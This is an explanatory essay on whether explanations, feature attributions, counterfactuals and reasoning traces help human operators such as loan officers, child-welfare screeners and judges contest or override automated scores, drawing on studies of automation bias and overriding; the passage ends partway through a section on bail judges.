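# Explanations and opaque scores: can people contest and override automated decisions?

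## What do a score, an explanation and a reasoning trace give the person who must decide?

Automated decision-making uses computer systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the people who make them. Lenders use it to screen loan applications, and employers use it to shortlist job candidates. A typical system takes recorded facts about a person and produces an estimate or a category. Many systems now rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases. The resulting model can contain millions of connected variables, too many for anyone to follow by reading it.

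The *operator*, such as a loan officer or a clinician, receives the system's output and can act on it or refuse it. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. Both may receive only an *opaque score*, a number or category without any account of what produced it. An *explanation* is any account of why the system gave that output, whether the system wrote it or someone computed it afterwards.

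In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that explanations should help people subject to a decision understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result in future. An operator's more immediate use for an explanation is to decide whether to follow the output.

### The loan case

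Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 0.40 chance of repaying a loan. The lender's threshold is 0.50, so the model recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the recommendation and makes the final decision, which may overrule it. According to *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026), mortgage lending often works this way, and the applicant then receives the decision with an explanation.

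The refusal depends on an estimate and a threshold. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write the rule as "approve if p̂(x̃) > τ", where x̃ is the facts the lender has on file about the applicant, p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment given those facts, and τ is the threshold. The lender chooses τ based on how many mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals it will tolerate.

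This means that the refusal can be wrong in more than one sense. If the file contains an out-of-date salary, or if the model misjudges people with this applicant's history, the true chance of repayment may lie above 0.50. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal epistemically incorrect. They call it normatively incorrect if this particular applicant would in fact have repaid. The difference matters, because a perfectly sound estimate of 0.40 implies that about 40 in every 100 similar applicants would repay, and the lender's rule refuses all of them. An officer who suspects a mistake may therefore be doubting the estimate, or may accept the estimate and still believe that this applicant is one of the 40. (Once the lender refuses the loan, nobody finds out.)

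### What the officer might see

The table sets out five forms that the output could take. The figures are illustrative.

| Form of output | What the officer's screen shows |
|---|---|
| Opaque score | Chance of repaying: 0.40. Recommendation: refuse. |
| Feature attribution | Average applicant: 0.62. Income: −0.12. Existing debt: −0.10. Eight months in current job: −0.08. No missed payments: +0.08. Result: 0.40. |
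| Counterfactual | With 5,000 more income, the applicant would have been approved. |
| Readable rule | If debt payments exceed 35% of income and the applicant has spent under a year in the job, the chance of repaying is 0.40. |
| Reasoning trace | The applicant has missed no payments, which counts in their favor. However, debts already take up much of a modest income, and the current job began only eight months ago. On balance the risk is too high. Refuse. |

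An officer who knows the threshold can use the opaque score to work out how far the applicant fell short, but not which entries in the file should be checked again.

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), assigns each fact a positive or negative weight according to its contribution. Cheng and colleagues point out that these methods are mostly post hoc, meaning that the lender trains the model first and a separate procedure then approximates how it behaves. The officer learns that eight months in the job lowered the estimate, but not why a short time in a job should matter, or whether it should matter for someone who has just finished a degree.

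A counterfactual describes a change to the applicant's circumstances that would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. To find one, a program searches for the smallest change to the application that gets a different result. It can do this by submitting applications to the model and observing the outputs, without access to the model's internals. The wording in the table follows an example in Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. The same applicant might also have qualified with less debt, or with two more years in the job, so someone has to choose which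 to display.

Readable rules are the oldest of these forms. Wachter and colleagues reproduce an example from the era of expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written by people. In the example, a tax cut is appropriate because its preconditions, high inflation and trade deficits, are both present. The rule an officer reads may be the actual procedure the model follows or a simplified summary of a more complicated model, and the two can look identical on a screen.

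A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before or with its answer. Cheng and colleagues built a mortgage system in which the language model writes a trace, condenses it into a short explanation, and then issues "Approve" or "Deny". They considered the raw trace too long and repetitive to show to anyone, so the loan officer reads the condensed version. Training rewarded the model when its answer matched a lender's actual decision in a public dataset of mortgage applications. The dataset records approvals and denials, but not whether borrowers later repaid. A further round of training rewarded politeness and an eighth-grade reading level in a separate message to the applicant, without changing the part of the model responsible for correct decisions. A single refusal can therefore come with a trace, a note to the officer and a letter to the applicant, each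 worded differently.

Language models can also put another model's output into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested whether they could restate a credit model's factor rankings, and whether they could work out those rankings unaided. It recommended using them to narrate rankings that someone can audit, not to replace the methods that compute the rankings. A loan officer reading a fluent paragraph about debt and job tenure may therefore find it hard to tell whether a model generated the text on its way to a decision or was retelling a decision that a different model had already made.

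### Accepting, overriding and contesting

The officer *accepts* the recommendation by adopting it as the lender's decision before that decision takes effect. This may take no more than a click. Barot's review for the French data protection authority, *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), describes the case of SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. Bank employees formally decided each application, but they followed the score so consistently that in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as the automated decision.

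To *override* the recommendation, the officer rejects it and makes a different decision, in this case approval. The officer does this at the same point in the process as accepting it, and with the same delegated authority. The lender may ask for a reason, but the officer does not have to persuade anyone else before acting. Barot adds that oversight is a formality unless the person can detect errors and can depart from the system's output or interrupt the system. If the software has no "approve anyway" button, the officer cannot override the recommendation, even if the job description allows it.

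To *contest* a decision is to challenge it after it has been made, by giving grounds for reversing it. The applicant can do this but cannot change the outcome directly, only press someone else to reconsider. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the decision subject receives information that can support a demand to revoke it. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. They also limit their account to fully automated decisions. In the loan case, a complete challenge would have to address how the officer used the 0.40 as well as how the model arrived at it.

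In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) argue that, besides information, people need a way to object and a process for reviewing the decision. European law gives some people a right to contest decisions about them. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, although keeping a good record does not by itself create a right to object. The paper also passes on a distinction between explaining a decision, by describing how it came about, and justifying it, by giving reasons that make it acceptable. For example, "The model gave weight to your postcode" could be an accurate explanation of a decision but a very poor justification for it.

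Contesting a decision differs from *recourse*, in which the applicant accepts the refusal as correct and changes their circumstances to get a better decision next time. The counterfactual in the table suits recourse well, since the applicant can try to earn 5,000 more and apply again. An applicant who believes the refusal was a mistake needs different information, such as proof that the lender recorded the wrong income. Huang and Grote describe recourse as a cooperative arrangement and contesting as an adversarial one, in which the lender may prefer that the applicant never finds the error.

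### Consent and veto

The value of an officer's power to override depends partly on what happens if the officer does nothing. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists ten levels of automation, from a system that offers no help to one that acts without any human involvement. At one of the middle levels, the system acts only if the user approves. At the next level up, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time.

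Under a consent arrangement, the refusal letter stays in a queue until the loan officer signs it, whereas under a veto arrangement it goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. If the officer is on holiday or has 200 other files to read, the letter is delayed under the consent arrangement but goes out under the veto arrangement. The FAA advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option.

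However, requiring a person's consent does not guarantee that anyone is checking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person *in* the loop, without whose contribution the process yields no output, and a person *on* the loop, who stands outside the normal course of events but can prevent, change or override the result. On this view, an officer who routinely signs every refusal is a step in the process and provides no oversight.

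The same choice arises with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Many ask their users for approval as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it. The timing of the request makes a large difference. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details, and that a request made after an irreversible action only notifies the person and gives them no control. For example, a lender may struggle to recover a loan it has already paid out, although it can still withdraw a refusal letter after sending it.

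### Overreliance, disuse and automation bias

An officer with full power to override can still use that power badly, by following wrong recommendations or rejecting right ones. The standard terms for these errors come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which covers automation in general, including aircraft systems. It uses *misuse* for overreliance on automation and *disuse* for neglect or underuse, which it links mainly to false alarms. Research on AI advice now tends to call accepting wrong advice *overreliance*. In the loan case, overreliance means signing a mistaken refusal, and disuse means approving an applicant the model correctly rejected.

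*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines misuse and disuse slightly differently. A person misuses an aid by relying on it when ignoring it would bring better results, and disuses it by ignoring it when relying on it would bring better results. These definitions apply to a general policy as much as to a single case, so an officer who always follows a model that outperforms every officer at the bank may be acting sensibly, even though they will accept all of its errors.

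Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse and disuse by looking at when people made mistakes. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, and about half contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid then indicated whether a soldier was present. It was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants erred with probability 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the researchers took these as the rates of misuse and disuse, respectively. Both figures probably include errors that participants would have made without any aid, because they saw each picture so briefly. Many later studies report the *correct rejection rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. An officer who overturns 30 out of 100 mistaken refusals has a correct rejection rate of 30% and has over-relied on the model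 in the other 70 cases.

*Automation bias* is a habit of mind that can lead to overreliance. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An officer who signs refusals without opening the files shows automation bias even if every refusal is correct. The FAA distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: failing to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it, and acting on a recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it.

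### The argument for showing reasons

The common argument for explanations is that an opaque score gives the officer and the applicant nothing to examine, while stated reasons let them check the grounds for a decision against what they know, and then accept, override or contest it on its merits. Recent work extends this argument to written reasoning. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) would require a structured rationale for every system action, to make the reasoning "visible and contestable". *ReTrace* (2025), which tested a tool that displays reasoning traces as diagrams, argues that people regain control over opaque AI systems when they can audit the whole reasoning process and not just the answer.

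## Why would stated reasons help someone overrule a machine?

The argument for showing reasons rests on five premises. For the loan officer, they are as follows:

1. The reasons are true to the decision. If the screen gives existing debt as a ground for refusal, then debt did lower the estimate.
2. The officer reads them before acting on the recommendation.
3. Checking the reasons takes less work than deciding the application from scratch.
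4. When the recommendation is wrong, the error shows up in the reasons, for instance as an old salary or a missing fact.
5. The officer may act on what the check turns up.

All five have to hold in the same case. If each held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about one time in three. Some failures also do more harm than others. An officer who ignores the reasons is in roughly the same position as with a score alone, but one who believes false reasons may sign a wrong refusal with more confidence.

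The fifth premise requires more than an "approve anyway" button. Barot notes that overriding a system can seem risky to the person in charge when the organization treats the algorithm as responsible for the decision. An officer who follows the model can point to it if things go badly, but has to answer alone for the result of an override.

### A fact the model may have missed

Stated reasons are most clearly useful when the officer has *private information*, meaning relevant knowledge that the system lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) includes tacit knowledge in this category. Suppose the applicant mentions by phone that they have just signed a contract for a permanent job. The officer believes, from experience with similar borrowers, that this triples the odds of repayment. Whether the news should change the decision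 depends on whether the model's score already reflects it.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the model's estimate of 0.40 corresponds to odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. If the model's data left out the job, the officer should multiply these odds by three, which gives 2. Odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 2 ÷ 3, also 0.67. That is above the lender's threshold of 0.50, so the officer should approve the loan. But if the job was on file, the 0.40 already reflects it, and multiplying by three would count it twice.

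In an intermediate case, the lender has recorded the new salary but not the permanent contract, so the estimate already reflects part of the good news. In the table, the contract then multiplies the odds by an assumed factor of only 1.4.

| What the model counted | Odds of repayment | Chance of repayment | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the new job | 0.67 × 3 = 2.00 | 0.67 | Approve |
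| The new salary only | 0.67 × 1.4 = 0.93 | 0.48 | Refuse |
| The new job in full | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 | 0.40 | Refuse |

A score of 0.40 alone is compatible with all three rows. A feature attribution that lists "eight months in current job" rules out the last row, because the file evidently describes the old job. If the attribution shows the effect of income but not the amount, the officer would still have to find out which salary the lender recorded.

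We can put a value on this information. In Statistical Modeling's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose designing and evaluating explanations for a specific decision, and using statistical decision theory to work out the range of performance the task allows. A threshold of 0.50 implies that the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default, say 1,000 each. Approving an applicant with a 0.67 chance of repaying then earns 333 on average, approving one with a 0.40 chance loses 200, and refusing earns nothing.

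If we ignore the in-between case, and the officer thinks the job is equally likely to be missing or counted, approving every such applicant would earn an average of 67 per application. If a list of reasons shows which applicants' jobs are missing, the officer can approve only those, and the average rises to 167. The list therefore adds 100 per application of this kind, and is worth checking if the officer's time costs the lender less than that.

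### How people combine advice with what they know

The officer in this calculation treats the new job differently depending on what the model already counted. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people use a cruder method, which the paper calls naïve advice weighting. People who do this average their own prediction with the algorithm's and always give the algorithm the same weight, even when they know something valuable that it lacks.

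In the loan case, an officer whose own estimate of the chance of repayment is 0.70 would arrive at 0.55 and approve the loan if they gave the model half the weight, but would arrive at 0.46 and refuse it if they gave the model four-fifths. Any fixed weight leads to the same decision whether or not the model counted the job, so it will be wrong in one of those two situations.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to give the algorithm a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed it too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. A second experiment introduced feature transparency, which means showing people what information the algorithm uses even if the algorithm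 itself remains a black box, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and toward using their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

These results support part of the argument for reasons, namely that people depart from advice more sensibly when they know what went into it. But the disclosure that helped gave much less detail than a reasoning trace, and a lender could provide it by listing the fields its model uses. Participants were also adjusting a forecast up or down, whereas a loan officer must either approve or refuse a real applicant.

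Double counting can also happen when the operator has no private information. An officer who has just read about an applicant's debts may take the 0.40 as a second, independent warning, although both come from the same entry in the file. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of AI advice depends on what it adds to what the person already knows, and people may combine the two imperfectly. A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and also did not account for the overlap between them. A list of reasons could in principle show a reader which information overlaps.

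### What it costs to check an answer

Knowing what the model counted is only one part of judging its output. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, Barot (2024) distinguishes understanding an output from evaluating it. To understand 0.40, the officer needs to know the scale and the threshold. To evaluate it and propose a better figure, the officer would usually have to reproduce the inference behind it. Barot cites a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes of decision-makers given statistical marketing forecasts. At best they tended to ignore reliable forecasts, and at worst they adjusted them and made them less accurate. Goodwin and Fildes noted that people had difficulty evaluating or disputing a score or percentage.

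*Verification cost* is the time and effort a person needs to find out whether an output is right. Suppose a full review of an application takes 30 minutes and checking two stated facts takes four. For 200 refusals, an officer would need about 13 hours to check the facts, instead of 100 hours for full reviews. But the officer could also click "accept" 200 times in a few minutes. The officer will therefore skip checking the reasons if it rarely turns up a problem, even though it is much faster than a full review.

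Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help someone decide with AI advice only to the extent that they let the person check whether the advice is correct. Their benchmark is *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which lets someone quickly check a solution that may take exponentially long to find. A path drawn through a maze, for example, is easier to check than to find.

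Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader check the machine's answer. In one example, a system answers "Ulm" when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. Reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. In another, a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlights look convincing, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, so the reader has to read the entire review to discover the mistake.

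To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies, including lending, bail decisions and trivia questions. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did equally well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. The evidence would be stronger if someone had sorted the explanations before running the experiments.

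They also give two reasons why explanations so often fail when they don't let the reader verify the answer. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so the reader sees nothing amiss. Or it may give a bad reason for a correct answer, which may lead the reader to reject it. Even a reader who doesn't reject it has to solve the problem from scratch. Barot describes an example of this second problem from a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), who tested a model on clinical cases with medical images. The model often chose the correct diagnosis but misread the images, so its reasoning was flawed.

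Fok and Weld's test is harder to meet in lending than in trivia. A loan officer can't confirm from the screen that an applicant will default, because that depends partly on future events. The officer can only check the inputs, such as whether the debts are real and whether anything is missing. In most cases, these checks can give the officer reason to doubt a refusal but can't show that it was wrong.

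This also affects how much the first premise matters. Fok and Weld consider *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the output, less important than verifiability in a single decision. That is true of Einstein's birthplace, because a reader can check the answer against the biography however the system arrived at it. But reasons have to be faithful when people use them to find out what a model has already taken into account. If the model used the new job but the list of reasons left it out, an officer who trusted the list would triple the odds a second time and approve a loan that should have been refused.

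### When the reason is clear but strange

An officer can check a stated salary against a payslip, but no such document exists for a stated rule. The officer has to judge whether, for example, a short time in a job is a sensible basis for refusal. Research on explainable AI mostly assumes that people can make such judgments. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most of it treats explanation as a way for interested parties to assess whether a decision is justified.

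Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people rely on intuition to get from an explanation of a decision to a judgment about whether it is justified, usually without acknowledging it. They call a machine learning model inscrutable if it is too complicated for a person to follow, and nonintuitive if a person can follow it but cannot see why the relationships it relies on should hold. An explanation can make a model possible to follow without showing why those relationships should hold.

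The officer's screen might give "applied after midnight" as a reason for refusal. The officer would understand the reason, but intuition would offer little help in deciding whether it reflects a real pattern in repayment, penalizes people who work night shifts, or is an accident of the data. Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition can pick out obviously good and obviously bad rules. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition cannot judge those. An officer who overrides every decision that rests on a strange reason will lose much of the model's benefit.

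Interactive tools do not necessarily solve this. Selbst and Barocas warn that when people change the inputs to a complex model and watch the score move, they may settle on a simple rule that happens to fit the few examples they tried. Selbst and Barocas propose documenting how developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. This would help a regulator or the lender's auditors decide whether the midnight rule belongs in the model, but it would be much less useful to an officer handling a single application with the applicant on the phone.

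### Would more overriding mean worse decisions?

The argument so far assumes that it is good for officers to override more of the model's mistakes, but psychologists raised a serious objection to this long before machine learning became common. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) compared experts' judgments with *actuarial* predictions, which apply a fixed statistical rule to the same kind of case. The rules generally did as well or better. A later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000), quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, found that the clinician's informal method was more accurate than a statistical one in no more than 5% of 136 studies.

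Dawes and colleagues also considered experts who could see the statistical prediction and depart from it, as the loan officer can. They concluded that such experts find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Meehl had earlier given the standard example of a justified exception. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people too often think they have found an exception this clear, and an officer impressed by an applicant's manner on the telephone may give it as much weight as a permanent contract.

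Stated reasons could do harm if they make people readier to overrule sound decisions as well as mistaken ones. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would have defaulted and 100 would have repaid. Given only a score, an officer overturns 30 of the mistaken refusals and 18 of the sound ones, which leaves 12 fewer wrong decisions than if the officer had never intervened. Now suppose that, given reasons, the officer overturns 50 of the mistaken refusals and 90 of the sound ones. The share of mistaken refusals corrected rises from 30% to 50%, but the lender ends up with 40 more wrong decisions than with no intervention. In this example, if both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding helps only when the officer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a mistaken refusal as a sound one. The same arithmetic applies to judges who overrule risk scores.

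Another reason to doubt that operators need explanations is that a model's reliability can be established without them. Huang and Grote point out that the standard method is to measure the model's performance on known cases, which works just as well if the model is opaque. A lender whose model has a good track record could simply tell officers to follow it. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added a negligible benefit. The study of radiologists similarly concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either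 the radiologist or the AI than to both.

The oldest reply, that every person is unique, is a weak one. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a recidivism rate of 80% in a group does not give any one member an 80% chance of reoffending, since each member is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and full knowledge of the causes would show which. But the officer does not know all the causes either, so the 0.40 may still be the best available use of the facts on file.

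A more promising question is what officers should do with facts that are not on file. A model that performs well on average may still be wrong about an applicant whose most important fact is missing. An officer who finds such a gap could enter the new job and run the model again. That adds the missing fact but leaves the weighing to the model, which does it better than people do. Similarly, participants in the third experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues did better when they used private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction instead of averaging it with their own. If the model has no field for the missing fact, the officer has to fall back on a calculation like the one above, where it is uncertain whether "triples" is right.

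Fok and Weld would judge such policies by "strategy-graded" reliance, which means following the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than the person. They concede a good deal to Dawes and colleagues by adopting this standard. They object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be correct, because two applicants with identical files can receive the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults.

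The concession applies only to answers that people cannot check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies images correctly only 10% of the time but gives explanations that always show whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the correct answers and work out the rest, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%, which is slightly better than they would do alone. The actuarial objection is therefore strongest in areas such as lending, where nobody can verify the answer at the time.

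Accuracy is also a limited standard, because a statistical rule can only be accurate about the outcome someone chose to record. Huang and Grote list cases in which that outcome was a poor substitute for the one that mattered, such as health costs in place of health needs. A model that predicts costs accurately may still direct care to the wrong patients. Selbst and Barocas add that legal questions are often about whether the basis for a decision is acceptable, for example under rules against discrimination. Evidence that formulas predict better than clinicians does not settle those questions.

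### Do human deciders meet the same standard?

Another objection is that, even if reasons are useful, machines shouldn't have to give better ones than people do. Huang and Grote describe critics who argue that a right to explanation demands far more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice normally provide. They cite Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who warn of a double standard and argue that human decision-making has serious transparency problems of its own, and that some proposals for explainable AI demand more than is necessary or helpful. A loan officer who refuses an applicant on a hunch can write "insufficient job stability" on the form afterwards, and nobody can inspect the hunch. If the lender has to explain its model's refusals in depth but can accept that phrase from the officer, it has an incentive to keep the officer even if the model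 is more accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues would still ask machines for the kind of reasons that people give one another to justify their actions, but not for an account of a system's internal workings. Most of what might appear on the officer's screen, such as a sentence about debts or a list of the facts that counted, is already of this kind. Huang and Grote also see counterfactual explanations as a partial answer, because they take little computation.

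The calculation about the new job applies equally to human advice. If a colleague looked at the file and said "I'd put it at 0.40", the officer would want to ask whether the colleague knew about the permanent contract, and the colleague could answer. The officer needs the same information about the model's score but can't get it from the score alone.

We can also arguably expect more of a model than of one employee, because a loan officer's odd assumption about job tenure affects only the files that officer handles, while the same assumption in a model affects every applicant to the bank. People with comparable power over others often have to explain themselves. Selbst and Barocas note that judges write opinions and administrators respond to comments. A judge's opinion may not state the judge's real reasons, but it gives the losing side something to challenge on appeal.

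## What do people do with a bare score?

The argument for showing reasons assumes that a person who sees only a score has no basis for overruling it. If so, operators without an explanation should either follow the score or depart from it roughly at random. Researchers have studied operators in flight simulators, child protection agencies, courts and hospitals. In nearly all of these settings, operators could see something besides the score, such as a case file or a patient, and that information often explains why they overrode the score.

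### Errors with and without an aid

Laboratory evidence partly supports the assumption. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published what Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that displayed an instruction whenever an event needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

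The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six of them, it displayed nothing, and students who had the aid missed 41% of these events on average, compared with 3% for students without it. On the other six, the aid displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 65% of these wrong instructions on average, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

These students were free to ignore the aid, and they could check it against another part of the same screen. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right 94% of the time. But students who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An explanation would probably have added little, since the best one available would have pointed to a gauge that was already in view.

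The aid still improved performance overall: students averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with it and 83.68 without it. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it did not.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today reports on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false engine-fire warning. The pilots had heard beforehand about five other indicators of a fire, yet virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

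Most people who follow wrong advice in these experiments have not checked it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system and received an automatic diagnosis of each fault. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on it across the studies. Few of those who had looked at every relevant reading followed it. The paper's own experiments suggest that people also make this error when they notice a contradictory reading but discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

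People can also be too quick to reject a bare prediction. Barot describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the human error rate was up to twice the algorithm's.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records. The score reflects the risk that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the child again. If the foster care score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

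After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the facts the tool used. As a result, screeners had seen wrong scores, although most were close to the right ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to compare the scores on the screen with recalculated ones and find out whether screeners had followed the wrong scores.

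Screeners investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They correctly rejected the other 43%, though each rejection required a supervisor's approval. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the calls whose score was too low and 15% of the others. Screeners were much less successful with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

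The tool didn't explain its scores or show the facts behind them. But screeners had the caller's account and could search the county's records. Those records still had the correct values for the facts that the tool had read as zeros. The screeners had also learned to do the job before the tool existed.

So the figures don't show that anyone noticed the fault. A screener who relied on an alarming call and a long family history would have investigated whatever the score. But screeners did pay some attention to the tool. Among calls whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

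It is less clear whether screeners' overrides improved decisions overall. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared screeners' decisions with a policy of investigating every child the tool rated high risk. That policy would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. In the first version of the analysis, the tool was more accurate than the screeners (51.0% to 46.5%). After the county supplied corrected data, the screeners were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They added that screeners do not share the tool's definition of a correct decision.

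The score's opacity did cause problems. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which screeners had been told little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative "game" of trying to figure it out.

The best evidence that people can use a bare score well is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial of a similar tool in another county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to look, but they did in at least 73% of decisions. Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although teams investigated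 both groups at the same overall rate.

The teams achieved this without simply following the scores or investigating more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for the new allegation and for what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, though they could not test this directly because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide. The teams also understood what information went into the score, and disclosing this kind of information helped participants in the forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

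### Bail and sentencing

Judges often override risk scores, but mostly not well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, based on their risk of missing a court date or being arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

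Judging the quality of these overrides is difficult for two reasons. First, a judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants but want to release more or fewer of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores. Second, nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released almost everyone below a given score.

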